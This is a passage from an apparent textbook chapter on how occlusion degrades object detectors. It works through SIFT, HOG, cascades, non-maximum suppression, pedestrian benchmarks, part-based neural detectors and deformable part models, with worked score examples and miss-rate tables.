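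Three matches always fit some affine transformation exactly, because their positions give six equations for six unknowns, so the positions alone cannot show that the matches are correct. The size and direction of each keypoint provide additional evidence. They bring the total to twelve measurements, and three false matches are unlikely to be consistent across all twelve.

The chance that false matches agree on a pose depends on the scene, so Lowe's program calculates how many to expect for that pose and accepts the object only if the probability that it is present exceeds 0.98. Lowe found that three matches can be enough for an object that takes up a small part of the image, but that a large object in a heavily textured image may need ten. Grimson and Huttenlocher (1989), in *On the Verification of Hypothesized Matches in Model-Based Recognition*, had earlier applied the same principle to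 edges, setting the acceptance threshold from the probability that a match arises at random.

SIFT can recognise an object that is mostly hidden because it needs only three correct matches. Suppose the stored view of a cereal box has 100 keypoints, and other groceries cover 80% of the box. About 80 keypoints disappear, and perhaps 8 more are lost because their patches overlap the edge of an occluder. If half of the remaining 12 are matched correctly from the new viewpoint, the program has 6 matches, twice the minimum. Fifty per cent is a reasonable guess for a flat surface, since Lowe's accuracy stayed above that level for tilts of up to 50 degrees. The descriptors of the visible keypoints stay nearly the same however much of the box is covered, unlike the coefficients in a standard eigenspace.

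Lowe supports his claim of recognition under occlusion with example pictures, whereas the eigenspace methods were tested for accuracy at each level of occlusion. In the best-known picture, the program finds a toy train and a toy frog behind other objects in a cluttered scene, where even a person may need a moment to spot them. This took less than 0.3 seconds on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. In another test, Lowe photographed a scene twice with the lamp in different places, and 273 keypoints matched correctly, any three of which would have been enough for recognition. The camera had not moved and nothing new covered the objects, so one should expect far fewer matches on a crowded shelf.

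### Where SIFT fails

SIFT needs texture. A plain white mug has few spots with enough contrast to become keypoints, and the patches around those near its outline include some background, so their descriptors change when the mug moves to another table. Lowe suggested adding features based on groups of edges for such objects. Shiny surfaces are also a problem, because their highlights move when the lamp or camera does. In the test with two lamp positions, the program found no matches in some regions where highlights or shadows had changed, such as the shiny top of a camera.

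Rotation in depth also limits SIFT. The 2004 version recognised flat textured surfaces turned by up to 50 degrees, but solid objects only up to about 30 degrees, so the database needs several views of each solid object.

The wide voting bins tolerate some deformation, such as a slight bend in a magazine. But if a cat curls up, the patches on its tail and head may still match while voting for different poses. Lowe noted that the fitting step could be extended to flexible objects, but the system he described used a single affine transformation for the whole object.

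SIFT also recognises particular objects rather than categories. It can find the same printed cereal box again because the printing is identical. Two tabby cats have different markings, so few of their descriptors match, and a black cat shares even fewer with either. Lowe left categories to future research. In 2006, Ponce, Hebert and colleagues wrote in *Toward Category-Level Object Recognition* that reliable methods existed for finding specific objects despite occlusion and clutter, but that programs could recognise only a limited number of categories in constrained settings, such as from particular viewpoints.

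### Bags of visual words

One way to recognise categories with local features is to match descriptors loosely and ignore their positions. Usually, a program collects descriptors from many training pictures and sorts them into, say, 1,000 groups of similar ones. Each group is a **visual word**, which might correspond to the corner of an eye or a patch of striped fur. To describe a new picture, the program assigns each descriptor to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. This description is called a **bag of visual words** because it records which words occur but not where. A classifier then learns which counts are typical of pictures with cats.

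Dropping the positions makes the method tolerant of deformation. A curled-up cat produces much the same words as a standing one, as long as the same parts are visible, and two different cats need only have similar patches. But SIFT also used the positions to separate the object from the background, since matches on the wallpaper did not agree on a pose. Without that check, every keypoint goes into the description, so if a picture has 200 keypoints on the cat and 1,800 on the living room, 90% of the description is about the living room. An occluder also distorts the description, by adding its own words and removing some of the cat's.

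Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues (2005), in *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories*, measured how much the background contributes to classification. Their method grouped each picture's descriptors separately, then compared two pictures by how much change it would take to turn one set of groups into the other. They tested it on PASCAL competition pictures of bicycles, cars, motorbikes and people. Annotators had marked where the objects were, so the researchers could separate the keypoints on the objects from those around them.

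In the easier of two test sets, the background keypoints alone were often enough to identify the category, presumably because cars, for example, usually appear on streets or in car parks. In the harder set they were much less informative, and for bicycles hardly better than guessing.

The researchers then combined the object keypoints with different backgrounds. When they trained and tested on the same kind of combination, the object keypoints alone gave the best results. Adding the original backgrounds made the results worse, despite the clues they contained, and adding backgrounds from random pictures made them worse still. A classifier trained on the original pictures also did much worse on test pictures with random backgrounds, so it had learned to rely partly on the surroundings.

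Classifiers trained on objects without any background did worse on ordinary pictures than those trained with the original or random backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a classifier that has never seen clutter does not learn to ignore it. They recommend training on the most difficult pictures available when the conditions of use are unknown.

Removing the background at test time improved the results, but a program would first have to locate the object to do that. Zhang and colleagues only asked whether a picture contained an object of a given category, and did not try to locate it.

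## Sliding windows: the HOG detector and partly hidden pedestrians

A bag of visual words can show that a picture contains a cat, but not where the cat is. Sliding-window detectors locate objects by testing a box, or window, at every position and scale. Nearly every pedestrian detector in the years after 2005 used Dalal and Triggs's way of describing the contents of that window.

### How the HOG detector scores a window

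Dalal and Triggs used a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels tall, which fits a person about 96 pixels tall with a margin on every side. At every pixel the program measures how sharply the brightness changes and in which direction, much as SIFT does around a keypoint. It divides the window into **cells** of 8 by 8 pixels and, within each cell, adds up the strengths of these changes in each of nine ranges of direction. These sums are the histogram of oriented gradients (**HOG**).

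A sunlit shoulder has much more contrast than a shaded leg. To even this out, the program groups the cells into **blocks** of 2 by 2 and scales the 36 numbers in each block to a standard length. Neighbouring blocks share cells, because each block starts 8 pixels after the last. Seven blocks fit across the window and 15 down it, giving 105 blocks and 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers.

A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the **bias**. It learns the weights and the bias from example windows with and without people. A weight is positive where people usually have an edge in that direction, such as the vertical edges beside the legs, and negative where such an edge counts against a person. Since every number belongs to one block, the total splits into 105 block scores and the bias:

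score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₀₅ + *b*

The program reports a person if the score is above a threshold, usually zero.

To find people of different sizes, the detector shrinks the picture in steps of about 5% and scans it again each time. If the window moves 8 pixels at a time, a picture of 640 by 480 pixels yields roughly 25,000 windows, and many more if the program first enlarges the picture to find people shorter than 96 pixels. To keep to one false alarm in ten pictures, the classifier can wrongly accept only about one window in 250,000, so it must require strong evidence before accepting any window.

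### What an occluder does to the sum

Suppose, as an invented example, that each block of a fully visible pedestrian contributes +0.03 and the bias is −2.0. The score is 105 × 0.03 − 2.0 = 1.15, and the program detects a person. Then a parked car covers the pedestrian's legs and hips, which fill the lowest six rows of seven blocks. These 42 blocks now contain a bonnet and a headlamp and contribute −0.02 each. The score falls to 63 × 0.03 − 42 × 0.02 − 2.0 = −0.95, and the program no longer detects the person.

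Each block the car covers lowers the score by 0.05, of which 0.03 comes from hiding evidence of the pedestrian and 0.02 from adding evidence against one. At that rate the score reaches zero when the car covers 23 blocks, or 22% of the window.

Skipping the covered pixels was enough to get the right answer in the cat example, but skipping the 42 bad blocks here leaves a score of 1.89 − 2.0 = −0.11, still just below zero. This is because the bias is set for the amount of evidence a whole body provides. A program that skips blocks also has to lower the amount of evidence it requires, and it will then mistake more of the background for pedestrians.

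In practice, blocks don't all contribute equally. Dalal and Triggs found that their detector relied mainly on the outline of the head, shoulders and feet, and traffic hides the feet most often. An occluder's edge can also spoil blocks that the occluder only partly covers. If the edge of a bonnet has much more contrast than the trousers above it, the edge dominates the block, and the scaling shrinks the numbers that describe the trousers.

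The scaling limits the damage from any single block. A HOG block can't contribute more than its weights allow, however bright the occluder is, whereas in Murase and Nayar's method one bad pixel could change a coefficient without limit. But 42 blocks that are each slightly wrong are enough to make the detector miss the pedestrian.

### Why a cascade makes occlusion worse

Viola and Jones's face detector, published in 2001, was an earlier sliding-window method built for speed. It compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles, such as the band across the eyes and the usually lighter cheeks below it. A precomputed table gives the total for any rectangle in four look-ups.

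Most windows look nothing like a face, so Viola and Jones arranged the tests in a **cascade**. The first stage makes a few quick comparisons and rejects a large share of the windows. The rest go on to the second stage, which makes more comparisons, and so on. If each of ten stages lets through 30% of the windows without a face, only about six in a million get past all ten.

Faces also have to pass every stage. If each stage passes 99% of them, a ten-stage cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If a scarf or a hand lowers the pass rate to 90% per stage, it keeps only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. This assumes the stages fail independently. In practice the same covered faces will tend to fail several stages, so the true figure for covered faces should lie between 35% and 90%.

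In a HOG score, a very clear head can make up for a hidden knee, but in a cascade, a strong result at one stage can't make up for failure at another. A hand over the eyes can make the eye band as light as the cheeks. If the window fails the first stage as a result, the program never checks the mouth and chin.

### How overlap suppression deletes people

A visible pedestrian produces many detections, because windows a few pixels away or slightly larger also score well. Detectors therefore end with a step called **non-maximum suppression**, which should leave one box per person. In their 2012 survey, Dollár and colleagues found two common versions. One, used with HOG, moves each detection towards the nearest cluster of high scores and keeps one box per cluster. The other discards the lower-scoring box of any pair that overlaps by more than a set amount.

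Suppose two people are each 100 pixels tall and 41 wide (the average proportions in the Caltech data), and one stands *d* pixels to the side of the other. Their boxes share a strip 41 − *d* wide and together cover 41 + *d*. The shared part is more than half of the total when *d* is less than 13.7 pixels, which is about 25 cm for people 1.8 m tall. Two friends crossing the road side by side overlap by more than half when a driver sees them from the side, so under the pairwise rule the program deletes one of their boxes.

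Non-maximum suppression will usually delete the box around the person behind, because occlusion has already lowered that person's score. Requiring an overlap of 0.7 before deleting a box would reduce the distance below which this happens to about 13 cm, but would leave more duplicate boxes on people standing alone.

A variant of the rule divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of the total area the two boxes cover. Dollár and colleagues report that it improves results overall. But if a child stands in front of an adult, the child's box lies entirely inside the adult's, so the overlap is 100% and the variant discards one of the two boxes. The ordinary rule gives an overlap of only 25% for a child half as tall as the adult, so it keeps both boxes.

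For years, the usual tests could not reveal these errors, because researchers measured classifiers on cropped windows, each with a person in the centre or no person, and never ran the clean-up step. In 2009, Dollár and colleagues compared these tests with results on whole images and found that the ranking of the detectors changed. Two detectors had learned to exploit artefacts at the borders of the cropped windows, and their developers had to correct them.

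### Sixteen detectors on the streets of Los Angeles

The Caltech Pedestrian benchmark, built from the Los Angeles traffic video described earlier, contains 350,000 boxes around some 2,300 pedestrians in 250,000 frames. In about 126,000 of the boxes (36%), the pedestrian is at least partly hidden. Of these, 10% are partly occluded (up to 35% of the body), 35% heavily occluded (35% to 80%) and 44% almost completely hidden. For the remaining 11%, the annotators could not draw a sensible box around the visible part, for example because the occluder ran diagonally.

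Occluders almost always cover people from below or from one side. Dollár and colleagues divided the body into a grid 3 cells wide and 6 tall, which allows 126 different visible rectangles, and found that seven of these accounted for nearly 97% of cases. A pedestrian detector for traffic therefore has only a few patterns to learn, and this encouraged much of the later work.

For the 2012 survey, Dollár and colleagues tested sixteen pre-trained detectors, including some of their own. The table shows the log-average miss rate of some of these detectors for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall.

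| Detector | Not occluded | Partly occluded | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viola-Jones | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| HOG | 66% | 84% | 96% |
| Channel features (edges and colour) | 54% | 73% | 95% |
| Several features plus motion | 48% | 73% | 93% |

The detector in the last row is the best of the sixteen at every level of occlusion, but it still missed 93% of the heavily occluded people. Dollár and colleagues had expected occlusion to do less harm to detectors built from parts, such as the deformable part model, whose part templates can shift. They were surprised that these degraded as much as the whole-body ones.

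Size is part of the problem, since the median pedestrian in the data is 48 pixels tall, about half the height HOG is designed for. On unoccluded people at least 80 pixels tall, HOG's miss rate falls to 44%. Training also matters, since most of the sixteen detectors were trained on INRIA, a set made mostly from holiday photographs of large, unobstructed people. But neither size nor training explains the rise across each row, because the height limit and the trained detector are the same in all three columns.

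Changes in body shape hurt detection less than occlusion did. In the 2009 tests, HOG missed 44% of unoccluded people whose bounding boxes had typical proportions and 61% of those whose boxes had unusual proportions, which often come from a wide stride or an unusual viewpoint. Partial occlusion raised its miss rate from 47% to 74% under the same conditions, and heavy occlusion raised it to 93%.

Those 2009 figures allow one false positive per image. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so the detector would raise 108,000 false alarms an hour. At 0.1 per image, the level that the log-average miss rate roughly represents, it would still raise 10,800. Many would be repeated detections of the same object, such as a lamp post, in successive frames, and a complete system can use tracking and other sensors to discard false alarms and recover missed people. But lowering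 the threshold until the detector finds the hidden people would clearly produce too many false alarms.

Detecting a pedestrian late is also a failure. At 55 km/h, a person who appears 80 pixels tall in the Caltech camera's images is 1.5 seconds away, and one who appears 50 pixels tall is about 2.4 seconds away. Someone who steps out from behind a parked car may first come into view even closer, and emergency braking tests also stage this situation.

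### Working out which blocks to ignore

The block scores that make the detector miss partly hidden pedestrians can also help to locate the hidden part. *An HOG-LBP Human Detector with Partial Occlusion Handling* (Wang, Han and Yan, 2009) adds texture features to HOG and maps the block scores across the window. If the blocks with negative scores form a connected region, such as the lower half, the program treats that region as occluded and runs a separate detector for the visible part, such as the upper body.

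This requires giving each block a share of the bias. In the invented example, spreading the −2.0 evenly over 105 blocks gives −0.019 each. Visible blocks then score about +0.011 and covered ones −0.039, so the map shows a positive upper body above a negative strip. The 63 visible blocks add up to +0.69, so the program can report a person.

However, the background can produce the same map. A signpost with a round top may score well in the head-and-shoulders blocks and badly everywhere else, just like a pedestrian behind a car. Wang and colleagues validated the method on pictures with artificial occluders, but the benefit on real pictures was small. Dollár and colleagues noted that the occlusion step had brought only a slight improvement. The published code they tested left it out, and missed 97% of heavily occluded pedestrians, against 96% for plain HOG.

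The map also depends on a linear classifier, because only a sum can be divided among the blocks. In *Occlusion Handling via Random Subspace Classifiers for Human Detection*, Marín, Vázquez and colleagues took a more general approach. They trained many classifiers, each on a random part of the description, and selected the ones that worked best alone and together. An object that hides the legs disrupts the classifiers that use the legs but not the others. Their stated aim was to find more hidden people without losing accuracy on visible ones.

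In *A Discriminative Deep Model for Pedestrian Detection with Occlusion Handling*, Ouyang and Wang kept the part detectors but treated the visibility of each part as a hidden variable, which the program has to infer. A low score for the legs should then count for less if the other parts suggest that something is covering the legs.

### Neural networks trained on parts

In 2015, Tian, Luo and colleagues replaced hand-designed features with neural networks in *Deep Learning Strong Parts for Pedestrian Detection*. Their system, **DeepParts**, divides the body into a grid 3 cells wide and 6 tall and takes every rectangle of at least 2 by 2 cells as a part. There are 45 such rectangles, from the head and left shoulder up to the whole body. They trained a separate network for each part, using a pedestrian as a positive example only if that part was visible. A person whose legs were hidden behind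 a car could therefore be used to train the head-and-shoulders network but not the leg network.

Another linear classifier combined the 45 scores. To save time, Tian and colleagues kept only the six parts with the largest weights, which raised the miss rate only slightly, from 11.9% to 12.3%. The six parts that worked best individually gave a miss rate of 15.3%, and six whole-body networks, made from three designs each pretrained in two ways, gave 15.5%. So the benefit came from combining parts that complement one another, not simply from averaging several networks.

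These percentages are for Caltech's standard subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% occluded. Dollár and colleagues chose it because results outside it were so poor. Of the hidden boxes, it includes the 10% that are partly occluded but not the 35% that are heavily occluded. Most papers quote results on this subset.

A detector can therefore improve on the standard subset while getting worse at finding hidden people. In *Multi-label Learning of Part Detectors for Heavily Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2017), Zhou and Yuan compared several networks on all three subsets. RPN+BF, a 2016 system, uses one network to propose boxes and a set of decision trees to score them.

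| Detector | Standard subset | Partly occluded | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG (2005) | 68% | 84% | 96% |
| DeepParts (2015) | 11.9% | 19.9% | 60.4% |
| RPN+BF (2016) | 9.6% | 24.2% | 74.4% |
| Zhou and Yuan (2017) | 10.0% | 16.6% | 49.2% |

RPN+BF beat DeepParts on the standard subset but was 14 points worse under heavy occlusion. Zhou and Yuan suggest that a whole-body detector is misled by whatever fills the rest of the window, which is the same problem as in the HOG example.

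Their own detector also uses parts, but its 20 parts share every decision tree. For each box, it averages the 15 highest part scores. It ignores the lowest five for the same reason that Leonardis and Bischof discarded the worst pixels.

Working out which parts to ignore helps a detector a little, but training it on partly hidden people helps far more. Zhou and Yuan rebuilt RPN+BF and got a miss rate of 58.9% under heavy occlusion instead of 74.4%, probably because they trained the network that proposes boxes on people up to 70% hidden. Including such people when training the trees lowered the miss rate to 56.6%, and learning all the parts together lowered it to 50.5%. Averaging the best part scores at test time removed only another 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues' occlusion map also gave only a slight gain.

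### Newer benchmarks and heavy occlusion today

Caltech became less useful as miss rates fell below 10%, because errors in its labels began to matter. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road data sets, points out that Caltech counts someone sitting down, or inside an enclosed walkway above the street, as a pedestrian. Caltech also treats unclear cases inconsistently. CityPersons, a successor, has more careful labels and covers 27 cities in Germany, France and Switzerland.

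Detectors trained on CityPersons still struggle with partly hidden pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) measured how often several of them missed pedestrians with different joints hidden. Hiding any joint raised the miss rate significantly, and hiding lower-body joints raised it most, typically when a person stood behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car with only the head and upper body visible. The detectors also missed more people standing with their legs together than people in mid-stride, and more people seen from the side than from the front or back. According to the paper, people waiting at a crossing often stand like that.

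A single "heavy occlusion" score combines people behind cars with people behind other people, although a detector may fail on them for different reasons. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) therefore separates pedestrians hidden behind objects, behind other pedestrians and behind both. It also relaxes the rule for matching boxes in dense crowds, where two people can overlap so much that a recorded miss may not be a real one.

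In crowds, detection can fail before overlap suppression. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) examined which parts of the image influenced a lightweight detector's output on CrowdHuman, a data set of densely packed people. In the unmodified detector, the responses to neighbouring people often merged into one diffuse blob, so there were no separate boxes to suppress. The modified version kept a distinct response for each person, even when only a fraction of the body was visible, and so found more of the hidden people.

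The most recent direct comparison uses KITTI, a benchmark of German road scenes. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. Some of the difference may come from distance, because the occluded pedestrians were 16.9 m away on average and the visible ones 13.2 m. The figures are not comparable with Caltech's, since KITTI's annotators judge occlusion by eye and the paper counts misses at a single threshold. Even so, 27% is far better than any classical detector managed.

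The paper's main purpose was to flag partly hidden pedestrians. The method estimates a pedestrian's distance in two ways from a single camera and treats a disagreement between the estimates as a sign of occlusion. It gave a heavily occluded pedestrian a higher occlusion score than a fully visible one 91% of the time. The result held within each band of distance, so the method was not just picking out people who were far away. A car could use such a flag to slow down for someone whose legs it can't see. The figure was 89% on the full set of annotated pedestrians, which includes those the detector missed, but on the road those people would have no annotated box and so could not be flagged.

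## Deformable part models under occlusion on PASCAL VOC

Occlusion hurt part-based detectors as much as whole-body ones in Dollár and colleagues' tests, although a part-based detector should lose only the legs when a car hides them. The deformable part model (DPM), the most successful part-based detector, looks for each part separately but has no way to leave one out.

### Parts on springs

In 1973, two researchers at the aerospace company Lockheed described an object as a set of rigid pieces joined by springs, known as a **pictorial structure**. Their model of a face had hair, eyes, a nose, a mouth and the two sides of the face. To find a face, the program looked for the arrangement with the lowest total penalty, which combined how badly each piece matched the pixels beneath it and how far each spring stretched.

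The search was very slow. The inventors estimated that matching six pieces joined in a chain to a picture of 1,500 pixels would take 75 seconds. Adding a spring between the last piece and the first would raise this to 25 hours. *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* (2000) presented a much faster algorithm and gave the slow search as one reason researchers had made little use of the idea.

**Constellation models**, developed around the same time, shortened the search by allowing parts only at a few distinctive spots that a separate routine picked out. They described the usual arrangement of the parts by a probability distribution, and allowed for hidden parts by scoring every possible combination of visible and missing ones. The amount of computation grows quickly. With 20 spots and 6 parts, each part has 21 options (one of the spots, or missing), which gives up to 21⁶, or about 86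 million, combinations.

The deformable part model (DPM) went back to connecting parts with springs and searched every position in the image, but it no longer allowed for a missing part. *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model* (Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, 2008) doubled the best average precision from the 2006 PASCAL person challenge and beat the best 2007 results in ten of the 20 categories. *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2010) describes the full version.

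### The score

A DPM has one coarse template for the whole object, called the **root**, and several part templates that use HOG cells half as wide. The root works like the HOG detector in the previous section. The parts capture finer detail, and each can shift away from its usual position, or **anchor**, at a cost. The score of a window is

score = *r*₀ + (*r*₁ − *c*₁) + (*r*₂ − *c*₂) + … + (*r*ₙ − *c*ₙ) + *b*

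where *r*₀ is the response of the root template, *r*ᵢ the response of part *i* where the program has placed it, *c*ᵢ the cost of shifting it there, and *b* the bias. If a part has moved *x* cells sideways and *y* cells up or down, the cost is

*c* = *d*₁*x* + *d*₂*y* + *d*₃*x*² + *d*₄*y*²

The program learns the four weights separately for each part. They start at 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 for a shift of one cell and 0.9 for a shift of three cells. Training keeps *d*₃ and *d*₄ at 0.01 or more, so that the penalty for moving a part never becomes negligible.

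The parts don't affect one another, so for each root position the program places each part separately, wherever its response minus its deformation penalty is highest. To do this quickly, it first calculates, for every possible anchor, the best value that each part can achieve nearby. It then looks up six numbers for each root position and adds them to the root's response. Trying every part position for every root position would be far too slow, because a typical PASCAL photograph has about 250,000 positions and scales, and six parts would require 6 × 250,000², or 375 billion, comparisons. With the lookup, the work grows with the number of positions instead of its square, and the 2010 version took about two seconds per photograph.

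### Hiding one part

Suppose a pedestrian model has a root, a head, a torso and legs, with a bias of −2.0 and the initial shift penalties. The pedestrian is mid-stride, so the legs fit best two cells from their anchor.

| | Response | Shift | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 |
| Head | 0.9 | 1 cell | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Torso | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Legs | 1.1 | 2 cells | 0.4 | 0.7 |

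The contributions add up to 3.0, so the score is 1.0 and the program detects the pedestrian.

Then a parked car covers the legs. The root's response falls to 0.3, because the bottom of its window now shows a bonnet. The program must still place the legs template. At its anchor, on the bonnet, the template scores −0.6. One cell higher, it scores −0.3 with a displacement penalty of 0.1, for a total of −0.4. A lamp post four cells away looks more like a leg and scores 0.7, but the penalty there is 1.6, for a total of −0.9. The program uses the highest total, −0.4. The overall score is now 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.6, and the program misses the pedestrian.

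Shifting helped slightly, since the legs contributed −0.4 instead of −0.6. But the car still lowered the score by 1.6, with 0.5 from the root and 1.1 from the legs. Without the legs, the score would still be −0.2, because the root includes the bonnet and, as in the HOG example, the bias is set for a whole person.

The program also places the legs on the bonnet. This can distort the final box, because the 2010 system estimates the object's edges from the positions of all the parts.

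### Training when nobody has marked the parts

PASCAL's training pictures have a box around each object but no labels for heads or legs, so the positions of the parts are unknown during training. Felzenszwalb and colleagues call these positions *latent*. A part's position is latent whether or not the part is occluded.

The method, called a **latent SVM** (support vector machine), alternates between two steps. In the first, the program uses the current model to find the best placement of the parts on each training object. In the second, it keeps those placements fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce

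½|*w*|² + *C* × (sum of max(0, 1 − *y* × score) over all training windows)

Here *w* is the list of all the weights, *C* is a constant, and *y* is 1 for a window with the object and −1 for one without it. An object window that scores 0.3 adds 0.7 to the sum, a background window that scores −0.2 adds 0.8, and a background window that scores −1.5 adds nothing. The first term keeps the weights small.

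In the second step, the part placements stay fixed on the objects but can still change on the background, because the model has to give every background arrangement a low score. A single picture can supply 100,000 background windows, so the program trains on the ones that are hardest for the current model to classify, then looks for new hard ones and repeats.

Alternating like this can get stuck on a poor model, so the starting point matters. The program first trains the root as an ordinary HOG template. It then places six parts where the root has its strongest positive weights, and makes each part template from a finer-resolution copy of the root weights in that area.

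Before training, the program also groups the boxes by width-to-height ratio and builds a separate model, or **component**, for each group. This gives the DPM a crude way to handle occlusion. A PASCAL box encloses only what is visible, so someone sitting behind a desk has a short, wide box and falls into a different group from someone standing in the open. In the later three-component version, one person component seems to cover the head and shoulders, another the upper body as well, and the third the whole standing figure.

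Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013) found in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* that, with root templates only, moving from one component to three raised the average precision for people from 0.12 to 0.30. They attribute the gain to the many people in the pictures who are cut off at various heights, for example by desks. But each component still has to place all of its own parts, and a person cut off at an unusual height fits no component well.

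### Four levels of occlusion

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) measured how much occlusion hurts the DPM on PASCAL's 2007 test set of Flickr photos. It compared the DPM with a detector by Vedaldi and colleagues that has no movable parts and relies mainly on bags of visual words and edge histograms. One of the researchers relabelled every object in seven categories as having no, low, medium or high occlusion, where "high" meant that many parts were missing or about 75% of the object was hidden.

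Ordinary average precision is unsuitable for comparing these groups, because precision depends on how many objects there are to find. If a detector finds half the objects in each group and raises 100 false alarms, its precision is 100 out of 200, or 0.5, in a group of 200 objects, but 500 out of 600, or 0.83, in a group of 1,000. Hoiem and colleagues therefore calculated precision as if every group had about 743 objects. In this example, both groups would then have a normalised precision of 371 out of 471, or 0.79. The table shows the DPM's average normalised precision.

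| Category | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Bicycle | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Bird | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Boat | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Cat | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Chair | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Dining table | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Aeroplanes were harder to detect as occlusion increased, as expected. The other detector's scores for them fell from 0.49 to 0.23, 0.08 and 0.00, much as the DPM's did, so movable parts gave the DPM no special protection.

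Bicycles and dining tables do not fit the pattern. Lightly occluded bicycles scored slightly higher than unoccluded ones, and dining tables scored more than twice as high when something covered a significant part of them. Hoiem and colleagues point out that both are usually partly covered. A detector trained on tables with chairs around them and plates on top can learn those objects as part of a table's normal appearance, and then score a bare table lower. Some of the variation in scores is probably due to chance, since a few of the groups are small.

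Hoiem and colleagues also looked at the 30% to 40% of objects that the detectors missed even at a very low threshold. That threshold allowed about 1.5 false alarms per image, so a car could not use it. Occlusion lowered the detectors' confidence but did not make an object more likely to be missed at this threshold. Size was the best single explanation, because the detectors missed nearly all of the smallest objects.

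### Why perfect robustness would add so little

For each characteristic, Hoiem and colleagues compared the DPM's overall score with its score on the easiest group, averaged over the seven categories. The overall score was 0.277. The easiest occlusion group scored 0.323, so a detector that handled every level of occlusion as well as the easiest would gain about 0.05. The easiest size group scored 0.445, a potential gain of about 0.17.

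The gain from handling occlusion is small because few objects in the test were heavily occluded. If 5% of aeroplanes were heavily occluded, raising their score from 0.03 to the 0.37 of unoccluded aeroplanes would add only 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017 to the average. The increase would be 0.17 if half were heavily occluded.

Clutter also caused fewer errors than one might expect, given that almost every window in a picture is background. For each category, Hoiem and colleagues took as many of the DPM's most confident detections as there were objects to find, and sorted the wrong ones by cause. Background, which included objects outside the 20 PASCAL categories, accounted for 22% of the errors on animals and people, 23% on vehicles and 29% on furniture. Eliminating all background errors would have raised average precision by only about 0.02 for animals and 0.04 for vehicles.

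Most of the confident errors involved real objects. For animals, 51% came from confusion with a similar category, such as a horse mistaken for a cow. For people, 56% were boxes in roughly the right place that fitted badly or duplicated another detection. The bottle detector often reported people, whose outlines are similar. (Hoiem and colleagues later corrected an error in some plots of how this mix changes further down the ranking, which does not affect the figures given here.)

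Occlusion probably causes some of the badly fitting boxes too. A box around a dog's head is correct if a sofa hides the body, but wrong if the body is in view. The pixels inside the box can be identical in both cases, so the detector has to look outside it to tell whether the body is hidden. The estimate of 0.05 does not include these errors, so it may understate the value of recognising occlusion.

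Hoiem and colleagues' biggest concern was that successful work on occlusion could look unpromising when judged only by overall scores, and that researchers might abandon new methods too early. They recommended testing such methods separately on occluded objects. They also warned that no detector can completely close the performance gap, because heavily occluded objects are intrinsically harder to detect.

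The mix of cases also depends on who takes the pictures. People who post a photograph of an aeroplane have usually chosen a clear view, whereas a camera on a moving car records whatever is in front of it. KITTI, the benchmark of German road scenes, contains 28,521 labelled cars. *Occlusion Patterns for Object Class Detection* (Pepik, Stark and colleagues, 2013) reports that 53% of them are partly hidden, often by around 60%, as are 41% of the pedestrians. The share can be higher still in a warehouse bin. An improvement that hardly changes a PASCAL score could therefore matter a great deal on a road or in a warehouse.

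### Modelling what does the hiding

As with HOG, a program that skips hidden parts has to accept detections on less evidence, so it mistakes more of the background for objects. *Object Detection with Grammar Models* (Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester, 2011) addresses this by making the program look for the cause of the occlusion. Its person detector has six parts stacked from the head down and can use all six or only the top one to five. If it leaves any out, it must place an **occluder** template below the last visible part. This template is trained to match what typically hides people, such as the edge of a desk. Each of the six options also has its own learned bias.

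The pedestrian's head and torso together contributed 1.5. If the constant for "head and torso only" is −1.4, the pedestrian scores 0.1 without an occluder template, and the program detects it. A coat on a stand, with 0.7 for a head-like shape and 0.6 for a torso-like shape, scores −0.1, so the program narrowly rejects it. An occluder template adds 0.4 for the edge of the bonnet in front of the pedestrian and −0.3 for the empty floor under the coat. The pedestrian then scores 0.5 and the coat −0.4, which widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.9.

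On the PASCAL VOC 2007 images, the model had an average precision of 0.467 for people, compared with 0.432 for a DPM trained the same way. Removing the occluder template lowered the model's score to 0.455. This drop of 0.012 is small, but it is measured over all the people in the test, most of whom may not have needed the template.

Because its parts are ordered, the model can only represent occlusion from below. It has no way to represent a person whose left side is behind a wall or whose head is behind a sign. Girshick and colleagues also considered inferring occlusion from the scores of individual cells, as Wang and colleagues had done with HOG blocks. They report that this works on the INRIA pedestrian images but not on the harder PASCAL ones.

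### Learning the common patterns

Cars hide one another in predictable ways, and Pepik and colleagues made use of this. In a row of parked cars, for example, each car covers part of the next. KITTI records the 3-D position of every labelled object, so the researchers could sort pairs of cars by the direction each one faces, which side the front car is on, how much of the rear car it hides, and whether the front car is itself partly hidden. They kept the patterns with at least 30 examples.

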